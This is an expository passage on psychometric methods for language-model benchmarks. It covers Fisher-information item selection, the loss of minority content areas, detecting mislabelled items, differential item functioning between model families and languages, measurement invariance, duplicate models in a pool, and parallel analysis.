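In the benchmark of algebra and history items, each algebra item loads 0.70 on the single factor that best reproduces the correlations, and each history item loads 0.21. If the correlations are tetrachoric, these loadings correspond to discriminations of about 1.7 and 0.4. For a model whose ability matches the difficulty of both items, an algebra item then contributes about 20 times as much information as a history item, even though both kinds of item measure their own subject equally well.

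Fisher information also does not penalise redundancy. The 2PL assumes local independence, so the information from several items adds up, and three wordings of one question count as three separate pieces of evidence.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use Fisher information to choose different items for each model. They first fitted a one-ability 2PL to the answers of 102 models on each of six benchmarks. To test a new model, their program starts from a provisional estimate of its ability and gives it the item most informative at that level. The program updates the estimate after each answer and stops after a set number of items. Weaker models therefore get easier items than stronger ones.

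One test measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same capability, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. With 50 items, the average error was 8.8 places with the item-selection method and 15.2 with accuracy on a random subset. The method also picked fewer items known to be mislabelled, averaging 0.01 in a selection of 100 MMLU items, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

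The method tends to avoid mislabelled items because they tend to have low discrimination. But items that measure an ability that only a minority of items measure also have low discrimination in a one-ability model, so the method will tend to avoid them too. Hofmann and colleagues tried models with several abilities, but these gave worse results.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the method to six safety benchmarks and also built short versions that use the same prompts for every model. They measured success by the rank correlation between the short and full versions for ten models held out of the fitting, averaged over many random splits. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six prompts per model were enough for a rank correlation of 0.91.

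AIR-Bench has 314 risk categories, so six prompts can cover at most 2 percent of them. This would be harmless if safety were a single ability, because any discriminating prompt would measure it. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single ability, since a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in the text it reads.

### What agreement with the full benchmark can detect

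A low rank correlation between the short and full versions clearly indicates a problem. The short version might have too few items, or the estimated discriminations might be mostly noise. A high correlation is weaker evidence that the short version is adequate. The ten algebra items would pass the 0.90 threshold that Spagliardi and colleagues used, even though none of them tests history.

Agreement with the total cannot reveal this loss because the total is mostly about algebra. Some of the agreement is also automatic because the total includes the ten items. The score on the ten algebra items correlates at 0.91 with the original total, but it would correlate at 0.86 with the total on a new 20-item version with the same mix of subjects. The set with seven algebra and three history items would correlate with that new total at 0.90.

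Lelièvre and colleagues cut a Kiswahili benchmark from 307 questions to 150 using the answers of ten models, after finding that all ten had answered the same 85 questions correctly. The ranking of the ten models did not change, but the domain of pragmatics and discourse lost 80 percent of its questions, and the pre-primary grade lost all of its questions. Almost any selection would have kept the models in order because their performance varied widely, and the same models had determined the selection. When Lelièvre and colleagues repeated the selection with each pair of models left out, a selected question was chosen again in 89 percent of the runs on average, but a selection this stable can still leave out the same domain every time.

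SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven safety categories. Spagliardi and colleagues found that, with more than 3,000 questions selected, random subsets had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.82 for subsets chosen adaptively by Fisher information. We would expect this if the most discriminating questions measured only part of what the total measures. It could also be the result of noise, because they estimated the discriminations from only 19 models.

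A more useful check is to correlate the short score with the full score in each content area, as in the last two rows of the table for the 20-item benchmark. Predicting ranks on other benchmarks, as Hofmann and colleagues did, helps only if those benchmarks also require the ability lost from the short version.

### Selecting within content areas

The usual safeguard is to decide how many items each content area should have before looking at any statistics. The builder then calculates each item's correlation with the other items in its own area and keeps the highest-correlating items in each area. In the example, a history item's item-rest correlation rises from 0.34 to 0.65 when it is calculated using only the other history items, close to the 0.68 for an algebra item among algebra items.

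Keeping seven algebra and three history items lowers alpha from 0.909 to 0.820. Part of that drop occurs because alpha tends to understate the reliability of a mixed test. A new version with the same seven-to-three mix would correlate with this one at 0.87. The rest of the drop comes from measuring two abilities with ten items, and the builder can reduce it by keeping more items.

Each content area needs a minimum number of items, not only a general aim of balance. Lelièvre and colleagues set their program to balance domains and grades, but it still emptied the grade that had few questions to begin with. The areas also have to be narrow enough. Steger and colleagues fixed the number of questions in each of the five health domains, but the version selected for consistency still narrowed the domain of health-promoting behaviour to nutrition.

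Some methods instead select items across levels of difficulty. One of the fixed short versions that Spagliardi and colleagues built takes equal numbers of items from four bands of difficulty. With 68 questions from SafetyBench, the bands raised the rank correlation from 0.68 to 0.84, but with six prompts from AIR-Bench they lowered it from 0.88 to 0.84. Difficulty bands protect against the attenuation paradox, but they protect a minority ability only if its items happen to be unusually easy or hard.

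Analysts who have identified several abilities can choose items for each one separately, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did with their three 25-item safety tests.

### Finding faulty items

When builders use the same correlations to find faulty items, they again risk flagging a sound item that has a low correlation because few other items resemble it.

Truong and colleagues took 997 questions from GSM8K, 88 of which an earlier revision had marked as invalid. They ranked the questions by average tetrachoric correlation with the other items, by item-total correlation, and by a scalability coefficient, which compares an item's covariances with what chance would produce. All three measures identified the invalid questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement between models. But each missed some of the invalid questions, and the three flagged partly different questions.

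For each of nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues then gave reviewers the 50 questions with the lowest average tetrachoric correlations. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and one of the creators of AIR-Bench. The highest share of flawed questions was 42 out of 50, the 84 percent mentioned earlier. Some flaws were hard to see without expertise. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread a seven as a three, which removed the correct option. An AIR-Bench prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that misunderstood it and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores.

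How impressive such figures are depends on how many flawed questions a benchmark has. By the criteria of the earlier revision, 9 percent of the GSM8K questions were invalid, so 50 random questions would include four or five invalid ones. But when Truong and colleagues had a language model review the first 100 questions and then checked them by hand, they found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of grading errors. At that rate, 50 random questions would include about 15.

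Hardy and colleagues proposed a different scalability coefficient. For each pair of items, they find the function that best predicts one item's score from the other's without ever decreasing, and calculate the share of variance that it explains. They attach a minus sign if the two items are negatively related, and then average over all pairs. To compare methods, they measured how often each one ranks a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one:

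| Method | High school maths | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coefficient | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Average inter-item correlation | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The new coefficient is clearly better than the item-rest correlation on high school maths and makes almost no difference on the other two sets.

Choosing items by explained variance could be riskier than choosing them by correlation for abilities that few items measure. For two right-or-wrong items with a positive correlation, the share of explained variance is the square of that correlation, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.1 becomes 0.01. In the 20-item benchmark, an algebra item's average correlation with the other items is 1.8 times that of a history item, and its average squared correlation is 2.4 times as high. Hardy and colleagues warn that their method may flag too many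 items on strongly multidimensional tests, and they recommend applying it within topics.

Plotting an item's pass rate against the models' scores gives more detail than a single correlation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* sorts 66 models into six groups of 11 by their score on the rest of MMLU and plots an item's pass rate in each group. For a sound item, the pass rate should rise from the weakest group to the strongest. With 11 models in a group, chance alone can easily move a pass rate by 15 percentage points, so only large dips are informative. The paper's possible reasons for a flat curve include ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key, and a skill that the total score underrepresents.

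Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the shape of the item response curve to detect wrong answer keys. They fitted two curves to each item, one in which the chance of success approaches 100 percent for very strong models and one in which it approaches zero. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to choose the official answer. Land and Bikel applied the test to 114 models and seven benchmarks, and checked the results against labels compiled by a strong language model. Of the 200 items with the highest scores on this test, 95 percent were mislabelled. Ranking items by low item-rest correlation did almost as well, with 98 percent of the first 100 items and 88 percent of the first 200 mislabelled. They calculated that correlation within each of 32 subsets of the benchmarks, which is another form of the safeguard for content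 areas.

### When a sound item has a negative correlation

A negative correlation looks like proof of a wrong key, but a sound item can have one too if the benchmark measures two abilities. Suppose an item has a loading of p on algebra and q on history, and all the other items measure only algebra. If r is the correlation between the two abilities in the pool, the approximation that Truong and colleagues derived for several abilities implies that the item's correlations with the others have the same sign as

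p + r × q

If p is 0.3 and q is 0.7, the correlations are negative when r is below −0.43. For a pure history item, p is zero, so any negative r makes them negative. p can also be negative, as when a safety benchmark mostly rewards refusals and a few items reward answering harmless requests.

An item is less likely to have a negative item-rest correlation when the benchmark includes other items on the same subject. In the 20-item benchmark, each history item correlates at 0.5 with the five other history items. Its item-rest correlation becomes negative only if the correlation between items from different subjects falls below −0.18, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.36 between the abilities. If there is only one history item among 19 algebra items and the abilities are unrelated, that item's true item-rest correlation is zero, and the estimate will be negative about half the time.

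A wrong answer key can produce correlations of similar size. Suppose strong models answer a four-option question correctly 80 percent of the time and weak models 20 percent of the time, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. If the key marks one of those wrong options as correct, strong models pass 7 percent of the time and weak models 27 percent. In a pool with equal numbers of strong and weak models, the item's correlation with a correctly keyed item of the same kind drops from 0.36 to −0.16. A reviewer cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the key is wrong or the question measures something that trades off against what the other items measure.

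When an item correlates poorly or negatively with the total, an expert can check whether it is faulty by solving it without looking at the key. If the expert's answer differs from the key, the builder can look at the answers the strongest models gave. If those models agree on the same alternative, the key is probably wrong. Scattered errors suggest a hard or ambiguous question. If the key is right, the expert can check the item's correlation with other questions on the same topic. A sound history item should correlate positively with other history items even if it correlates negatively with algebra items. If there are no other questions on the topic, the builder has to write some before this check is possible.

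Even an expert needs a definition of the construct to decide whether a sound question belongs on the benchmark. Reviewers of the Kiswahili and English questions rejected some for testing knowledge of linguistics rather than what a teacher needs to know, a problem they could not have found from correlations. They judged whether each question was sound separately from whether its domain and grade labels were right, so they corrected wrong labels instead of deleting the questions.

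Deleting items for a good technical reason can still remove content. *Testing and Validating Green Dental Laboratory 'Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice' (KAP) Scale* describes a questionnaire for dental technicians with four negatively worded items in its attitude section. Their item-rest correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for the positively worded items, probably because of the wording. Without them, the scale had an alpha of 0.98. But those four items were the ones about the financial and practical burdens of environmentally friendly work, which the developers suggest measuring with a separate set of questions in future versions.

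## How a mixed pool of models distorts the statistics of each item

The correlations that benchmark builders use to select items and find faulty ones depend on which models are in the pool. A typical pool mixes old and new models, small and large ones, and models from developers with different training methods. Differences between these groups can create a correlation between an item and the rest of the test, or cancel one that exists within every group.

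### Covariance within and between groups

If we divide a pool into groups, the covariance of any two scores is the sum of two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within the groups + covariance of the group means

The argument that a single ability never produces negative correlations used the same identity, with levels of ability in place of groups. With two groups of equal size, the second part of the identity is the difference between the group means on one score times the difference on the other, divided by four.

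Suppose a pool has equal numbers of weaker and stronger models. Within each group, the rest score (the score on all the other items) has a standard deviation of 1, and the two group means are 2 apart. The variance of the rest score across the pool is then 1 + (2 × 2)/4 = 2, and its standard deviation is 1.41. Here is what pooling does to three correlations:

| | Within each group | In the pool |
|---|---|---|
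| Rest score and an item that 20% of the weaker group and 80% of the stronger group pass | 0 | 0.42 |
| Rest score and an item that 70% of the weaker group and 30% of the stronger group pass | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Two abilities on which the groups differ by 2 standard deviations | 0 | 0.50 |

The item in the top row might be about a recent event. Most newer models answer it correctly and most older ones don't, but within each generation the better models are no more likely to get it right. The covariance within the groups is zero, and the covariance of the means is (0.6 × 2)/4 = 0.30. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.5 and 1.41, gives a correlation of 0.42. That is well above the usual cut-off of 0.30, although the item doesn't help rank models of the same generation. The correlation also depends on the mix of models, and is only 0.21 if the newer generation makes up a tenth of the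 pool.

The item in the middle row might be a harmless question that sounds dangerous, where a model gets credit for answering. The stronger models refuse it more often because their developers trained them to be cautious. Within each group, the item has a standard deviation of 0.458, so its covariance with the rest score is 0.4 × 0.458 = 0.183. The covariance of the group means is (−0.4 × 2)/4 = −0.20, which nearly cancels it. If the pass rates were 80 and 20 percent, the pooled correlation would be −0.20, and a benchmark builder looking for wrong answer keys would flag a valid question.

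In the bottom row, algebra and history ability are unrelated within each group, but the stronger models are better at both. The pooled covariance is (2 × 2)/4 = 1 and each ability has a pooled variance of 2, so the correlation is 0.50. The pool therefore has a general factor that neither group has. If a test has five algebra and five history items that each load 0.7 on their own subject within a group, its omega hierarchical is zero in each group and 0.62 in the pool. The general factor reflects a real difference between generations, since newer models are better at both subjects, but it doesn't help someone choose between two models of the same generation.

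### Restriction of range

A pool can also distort correlations by being too uniform. Suppose an item has a correlation of 0.40 with the total score across all models, and a builder recalculates it for only the leading models, whose totals have half the spread. In the full pool, the total explains 0.40² = 16 percent of the item's variance and leaves 84 percent unexplained. Halving the spread cuts the explained part to a quarter, or 4, while the unexplained part stays at 84. The correlation is now the square root of 4/88, or 0.21. (For right-or-wrong items this is an approximation, because their unexplained variance changes with the pass rate.)

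Psychometricians call this restriction of range. An item would need a correlation of 0.53 in the full pool to still have a correlation of 0.30 among the leading models.

Selecting models by their total score can make two abilities negatively correlated in the selected group, even if they are positively correlated across all models. Suppose algebra and history ability have a correlation of 0.5 across all models, and an analyst selects a group in which the sum of the two has half its original spread, while their difference keeps its full spread. The correlation in that group is −0.14, a milder form of the trade-off seen earlier among models with equal scores. A leaderboard that lists only top models can therefore show a trade-off between skills that comes entirely from how the models were selected.

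### Where the groups come from

The most obvious way to group models is by generation. Paquin and Jain's MMLU data include 99 early models, such as Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2, and 606 recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in each group, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.832. Estimation noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.967, so the relative difficulty of the questions has changed somewhat between generations.

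Models in a pool also differ in what they were trained to do. Land and Bikel included six reward models, which developers train to score the answers of other models. Most of these did better than their own average on benchmarks about which of several answers people prefer, and worse on factual multiple-choice questions. The deviations were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across models. Models trained to refuse harmful requests form a similar group on safety benchmarks, as do base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

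Groups can also come from the way people run the test. The Open LLM Leaderboard recorded the probability that a model assigned to each answer option on MMLU, while HELM recorded whether the model's answer was correct. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* put both sources on one scale and found that estimated abilities differed systematically between them. The probability a model assigns to the correct option immediately after the prompt can differ from its chance of answering correctly after reasoning. Merging the two sources without a correction adds a group difference unrelated to the models.

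### Reliability in a mixed pool

A reliability coefficient also mixes differences within groups with differences between groups. In the earlier pool, half the models have an 80 percent chance of answering each item correctly and half have a 20 percent chance. Any two items have a correlation of 0.36, so a ten-item test has an alpha of 0.85. Within either half, all models have the same chance, so their scores differ only by luck and alpha is zero. The test separates the halves well, but it can't help someone choose between two models in the strong half.

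Geldhof, Preacher and Zyphur (2014) warn of this problem in clustered samples, such as pupils within classrooms and schools. *Multiple-Component Measurement Instruments in Heterogeneous Populations* argues that one test can have a different alpha in each subpopulation, and that researchers should check whether these values are equal before reporting a single value. Muthén (1989) raised the general problem for factor models in *Latent Variable Modeling in Heterogeneous Populations*, constructing artificial mixtures of populations and finding "strongly distorted results" when the analysis ignored the mixture.

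### A single factor that stands for different abilities

In the examples so far, an analyst who knew the groups could find the distortion by analysing each group separately. Beauducel and Hilger studied a case where separate analyses would not reveal it.

Suppose half of the models solve maths word problems by calculating, and the other half use an unrelated ability, recalling similar problems from their training data. Every problem has a loading of 0.7 on whichever ability a model uses, so within each group any two problems have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the two groups also have the same average scores, every pair has a correlation of 0.49 in the pool too. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.7 then fits the pooled data perfectly, but a high factor score means good calculation in one group and good recall in the other.

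Beauducel and Hilger (2021), in *Heterogeneous item populations across individuals*, prove this for any number of unrelated abilities, assuming equal loadings. The correlations remain the same even if every test-taker uses a different ability, as long as each relies on the same ability for all the items. In the example, no statistic calculated from the answers could reveal the two groups, because both produce the same distribution of answers. An analyst would need outside evidence, such as results on newly written problems, where models that rely on recall should do worse.

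The result is different if each test-taker draws on a randomly chosen ability for each item. Beauducel and Hilger had in mind tests that pick items at random from a large bank, so that different people answer different questions. With q equally common and unrelated abilities, two items draw on the same ability only 1/q of the time. The correlation between them is then λ²/q, where λ is the loading on the ability in use, and a factor analysis finds loadings of λ/√q. A loading of 0.5 in the pool could therefore come from:

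- one ability with loadings of 0.5
- two abilities with loadings of 0.71
- three abilities with loadings of 0.87

Since no true loading can exceed 1, a pooled loading above 0.71 (1/√2) rules out a random mixture of two or more unrelated abilities. This threshold does not apply to the calculation and recall example, where each model uses one ability throughout and the pooled loadings can take any value.

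Beauducel and Hilger also propose a test for random mixtures. It takes the sum and the difference of two item scores and rescales each to a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are normally distributed and depend on one ability, about 10 percent of test-takers are more than one standard deviation from the mean on both. In one simulated mixture of two abilities, only 5.6 percent were. With loadings of 0.90, the test detected a mixture of two unrelated abilities in 66 percent of samples of 250 people and 90 percent of samples of 500. With loadings of 0.70, it did so in only 28 percent of samples of 1,000.

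When the two abilities had a correlation of 0.4, the detection rate never exceeded 76 percent, even with 1,000 people. The test also needs continuous scores, so on a benchmark it would apply to subject scores, not single right-or-wrong items. Few benchmarks have been run on enough models for the test to be useful.

### Differential item functioning

An item has differential item functioning, or DIF, if members of two groups who have the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly. A difference in overall pass rates does not establish DIF, because one group may have higher ability. An item can also have DIF when both groups pass it equally often.

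The most common check is the Mantel-Haenszel test, which *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) describes as a series of two-by-two tables, one for each total score. Few language models share exactly the same score, so analysts usually sort them into bands. Here is an invented example with 40 models from each of two developers, P and Q:

| Ability band | P: passed | P: failed | Q: passed | Q: failed | Pass rates |
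|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 40% and 20% |
| Middle | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 60% and 40% |
| High | 8 | 2 | 17 | 8 | 80% and 68% |
| All models | 22 | 18 | 22 | 18 | 55% and 55% |

Both developers' models pass the item 55 percent of the time. But Q has more strong models, and in every band Q's models do worse than P's. The test combines the bands into an average odds ratio. In each band, we multiply the number of P's models that passed by the number of Q's that failed and divide by the number of models in the band. The sum over the three bands is 1.28 + 1.80 + 1.83 = 4.91. Doing the same with P's failures and Q's passes gives 0.48 + 0.80 + 0.97 = 2.25. The ratio is 4.91/2.25 = 2.2, so at equal ability the odds of passing are about 2.2 times as high for P's models as for Q's.

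*Refining Effect-Size Measures* gives an example in which one group has a 50 percent chance of answering an item correctly and another group of the same ability has about a 39 percent chance, an odds ratio of about 1.56. The Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation, grades differential item functioning (DIF) on a scale that many researchers have adopted. An item gets an A, for negligible DIF, if the ratio is below about 1.53 or the gap is not statistically significant. An item with a ratio above about 1.89 can get a C, for large DIF.

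The invented item would get an A for this reason. Without DIF, we would expect 19.3 of P's models to pass, and 22 did. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four. Eighty models are therefore too few to tell whether a sizeable DIF in a single item is real.

### DIF between model families and developers

Paquin and Jain ran the Mantel-Haenszel test on MMLU with ten ability bands, comparing the 319 Llama models in their pool with three other families of open models. They graded 42.9 percent of the items B or C for Mixtral, 44.9 percent for Solar and 30.2 percent for Yi. In all three families, the share was about seven percentage points higher among STEM items. This gap remained when they repeated the test with ability bands based only on the 4,714 items graded A throughout. This step, called purification, keeps items with DIF from distorting the bands.

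These percentages are high for a benchmark whose STEM and non-STEM abilities correlate at 0.965. Both findings can hold because the DIF test compares models of equal overall ability. If some items are unusually easy for Mixtral models, others must be unusually hard, and the differences roughly cancel over the whole benchmark. If each item favoured one family or the other by 10 percentage points, with the direction chosen at random, the average advantage would typically be about 0.3 points over 1,000 items and about 2 points over 25. DIF therefore matters more for short versions of a benchmark.

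Some of the DIF probably reflects individual base models rather than whole families. If most models in a family are fine-tuned copies of one base model, a question that this model happened to get wrong will look harder for the entire family.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for DIF between developers on HarmBench, using 81 models and 398 prompts. Only OpenAI, with 21 models, and Anthropic, with 11, met their minimum of eight models per developer. They simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded the largest values the simulations usually produced. Without this stricter threshold, testing 398 items separately at the 5 percent level would produce about 20 false alarms.

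When Stewart and colleagues matched models on overall refusal ability, a few HarmBench items still showed a gap between developers. Most of these gaps disappeared when they matched models on the ability to refuse the same kind of request as the item. HarmBench has three kinds: direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

A second ability can look like DIF. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of direct and copyright requests. One developer's models refuse 80 percent of the direct requests and 60 percent of the copyright requests, while another's refuse 60 percent and 80 percent. Both average 70 percent, so they count as equally able. Every copyright item then seems to favour the second developer, with an odds ratio of 2.7. Matching models on their copyright scores removes the gap, because models with equal copyright scores have equal chances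 on each copyright item.

Stewart and colleagues say their result fits this explanation but doesn't rule out real differences between developers in particular domains. The finer matching could also have removed the flags by making the test less able to detect such differences. If two developers differ greatly in one domain, most of the ability bands for that domain contain models from only one of them, so few bands allow a comparison.

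Translation is another source of DIF. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages. Between languages, the average rank correlation was 0.50 for the problems' difficulty but only about 0.10 for their discrimination. A benchmark builder who picks the most discriminating items in English therefore has little reason to expect them to discriminate well in Telugu.

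Dhar and colleagues separated shifts in individual items from a general difference between languages by using anchors, the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. If the anchors are 1 unit harder in Swahili than in English on the ability scale, an item that is 2.5 units harder has a DIF of 1.5, because the other unit comes from the language. They found that the instability came from particular items, not whole languages. On their translated MMLU questions, the order of difficulty was more consistent across languages for science and medicine than for other subjects.

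### Measurement invariance

DIF concerns single items, while measurement invariance concerns a whole test. It holds if people or models with the same level of the latent trait have the same distribution of answers, regardless of group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations.

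Researchers check measurement invariance in steps of increasing strictness. Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a given increase in the trait raises answers by the same amount in each group. Scalar invariance further requires equal intercepts, which are the expected answers at a fixed level of the trait. Suppose people and language models are equally extraverted on average, but the models give answers 0.8 points higher on every item of a five-point scale. The loadings are equal but the intercepts differ, so the models' average score is 0.8 points higher even though they are no more extraverted. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) holds that direct comparisons between groups are uninterpretable without scalar invariance, or its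 equivalent for answers on a rating scale.

Researchers often give language models personality questionnaires designed for people, and these questionnaires usually fail such checks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models the BFI-2, a questionnaire about five broad traits. The models tended to agree with statements regardless of their content, by up to 1.5 points on the rating scale. The factor structure found in people did not fit the models' answers, even where coefficient alpha looked acceptable.

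A calculation shows how a tendency to agree can produce this combination. Suppose a scale has five statements such as "I am talkative" and five with the opposite meaning, such as "I am quiet", which researchers score in reverse. The trait and the tendency to agree are unrelated, and each accounts for 30 percent of the variance in every answer. Two statements worded in the same direction then have a correlation of 0.6. After reverse scoring, two oppositely worded statements have a correlation of zero, because the trait raises it by 0.3 and the tendency to agree lowers it by 0.3. The ten items have an alpha of 0.78, but they form two unrelated factors that follow the wording. *A validity-guided workflow* reports the same pattern in real data, with factors that reflect the direction of scoring and not the intended traits.

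*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested four models that answered a personality questionnaire as particular people. When the prompts contained only demographic facts, two of the models' answers had the same factor structure as the people's. The researchers had to remove a reverse-worded openness item for DeepSeek V4-Flash and several items for Qwen 3.5 Plus, including four reverse-worded agreeableness items. Sharing a factor structure, called configural invariance, is the weakest level of invariance, so it does not justify comparing average scores even for the two models that matched.

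*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared 50 models with one another, rather than with people, on 45 human questionnaires. A single component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance between models, even though the questionnaires measure many distinct traits in people. Models that scored higher on this component tended to attribute more conscious experience to themselves and to give fewer socially desirable answers. Developers' different choices about how their models should describe themselves could contribute to this pattern, just as a gap between generations made algebra and history look like one ability.

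### Near-copies as separate respondents

Standard errors and significance tests usually assume that respondents are independent, but in a pool of language models, many respondents are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 MMLU models include 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model), and these come from only 50 combinations of base family and size.

Copies of a model can create correlations between items. Suppose eight unrelated models answer two items. Two models pass both, two pass only the first, two pass only the second and two pass neither, so the correlation between the items is zero. Someone then uploads eight lightly tuned copies of a model that passed both, and the copies give the same answers as the original. Of the 16 models, 12 pass each item and 10 pass both, so the correlation is 0.33. If the eight copies came from a model that passed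 only the first item, the correlation would be −0.33.

Copies also make estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose 1,000 models form 50 clusters of 20, and the answers of two models in the same cluster to a given item have a correlation of 0.8. The pass rate is then as uncertain as it would be with 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 62, independent models. For an item with a pass rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 6.4 percentage points, four times the 1.6 points obtained by treating all 1,000 models as independent.

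Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for item parameters estimated from 1,000 models, citing a correlation of 0.992 between the difficulties from two random halves of their pool. But a random split puts copies of the same base models in both halves, so it can't detect whether the difficulties depend on which families are in the pool. Comparing early and recent models, which come mostly from different families, is a more demanding test, and there the correlation was 0.832. Paquin and Jain accept that copies inflate quantities that count models. After they removed duplicates, the share of the top 50 STEM models missing from the top 50 by total score rose from 22 to 28.8 percent.

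Running the same model many times does not help either, because repeated runs reduce the noise in that model's answers but add no independent respondents (*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters*).

Related models also complicate corrections for selecting the best of several versions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) notes that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one platform before a release and published the best. If the variants were equally good and their scores differed only by independent luck, the best score would be about 2.0 standard deviations above the average. If the luck of any two variants had a correlation of 0.8, because they fail mostly the same items, the best score would be only about 0.9 standard deviations above. A correction that assumes independence would therefore subtract more than twice as much as it should.

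### Remedies and their costs

When the groups are known, an analyst can subtract each group's average from both the item and the rest score before calculating the correlation. The correlation is then 0 for the question about a recent event and 0.40 for the harmless question that sounds dangerous. This adjustment uses only one degree of freedom per group, so it works with a fairly small pool.

But removing the differences between groups also removes real differences in ability. Suppose an item measures one ability equally well in both groups, and its correlation with the rest score is 0.40 in the pool. If the standard deviation of the rest score is 1.41 in the pool and 1 within each group, the correlation within each group is 0.29. A builder who keeps the cut-off of 0.30 would delete a sound item, so cut-offs for statistics within groups have to be lower.

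Calculating the correlation separately in each group can show that an item works in one group and not in another, but the estimates are much noisier. If an item is unrelated to the rest score, its estimated correlation is typically about 0.03 from zero with 1,000 independent models, 0.22 with OpenAI's 21 models and 0.32 with Anthropic's 11.

Muthén recommends a model that needs fewer respondents, called MIMIC (multiple indicators and multiple causes). It fits a single set of loadings to the whole pool and lets group membership affect the latent ability and, where necessary, individual items. An effect on the ability means one group is stronger, and an effect on an item means the item has DIF. The smaller number of respondents is enough only if the loadings are the same in each group.

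If the groups are unknown, analysts can use a factor mixture model. Lubke and Muthén (2005), in *Investigating Population Heterogeneity With Factor Mixture Models*, give the example of a maths test taken by children who have mastered a skill and children who have not. The model sorts the children into classes while fitting a factor model within each class. The analyst has to set the number of classes in advance, then compare how well versions with different numbers fit. Factor mixture models require estimating many more quantities, so they are poorly suited to a matrix with 50 models.

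To deal with copies, Land and Bikel left out models so that no two in their pool had a correlation of 0.8 or more between their patterns of right and wrong answers. This left 114 models, with a highest correlation of 0.78. The rule can be applied without knowing where a model came from, but it can also remove unrelated models. Suppose strong models pass the easy half of a benchmark's items 95 percent of the time and the hard half 5 percent of the time. Two unrelated strong models would then have a correlation of 0.81. On such a benchmark, it is better to compare which wrong answers two models choose, as Kim and colleagues did, or to use records of which base model each one came from.

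Resampling by family avoids discarding any models. The analyst draws whole families at random, with replacement, recalculates the item statistics and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on which families are in the pool. This works reasonably well with 50 families, but five or six are too few, and the error bars tend to be too narrow.

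## Testing for one ability with few models and many items

Psychometricians designed most tests of unidimensionality for hundreds or thousands of people answering a few dozen items, whereas benchmarks usually have few models and many items. With 29 models, the plain correlation between two unrelated items typically differs from zero by about 0.19. Analysts therefore need to know what result a test gives when only one ability is present before they interpret its result.

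### The eigenvalue plot and parallel analysis

An eigenvalue plot, or scree plot, shows the eigenvalues of the item correlation matrix from largest to smallest. If a test measures one ability, we expect one large value followed by a flat tail, but the analyst has to judge by eye where the tail begins. The Kaiser criterion instead counts every eigenvalue above 1, the variance of a single item. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* found in simulations that both methods perform poorly.

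The Kaiser criterion greatly overcounts abilities when a benchmark has far more items than models. Suppose 29 models answer 428 unrelated items. Only 28 eigenvalues can be above zero, and they must add up to 428, so they average 15.3. Random-matrix theory predicts that they range from about 8.5 to 23. All 28 exceed the criterion's threshold of 1, so it would count 28 abilities even though the items have none in common.

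The psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to correct for this. The analyst simulates many datasets with the same numbers of respondents and items as the real data but no relationship between the items, and calculates their eigenvalues. The analyst then counts factors from the largest observed eigenvalue down, stopping at the first that doesn't exceed the simulated eigenvalue of the same rank. Horn compared each eigenvalue with the simulated average, which unrelated data exceed about half the time, so many analysts now use the 95th percentile of the simulated values. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites a 1986 comparison of five methods in which parallel analysis was consistently accurate and about 65 percent of its errors were overestimates of the number of factors.

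The number of factors that parallel analysis finds can depend on how the analyst simulates unrelated data. *Searching for G* reanalysed people's answers to a short reasoning test. When the random eigenvalues came from simulated normal data, parallel analysis gave five factors, though the fifth had an eigenvalue of 0.10, barely above the random value of 0.07. When the random eigenvalues came from resampling the real answers, it gave at most three. For right-or-wrong items, the simulated data should at least have the same pass rates as the real data. Stewart and colleagues matched their random matrices to HarmBench in this way.

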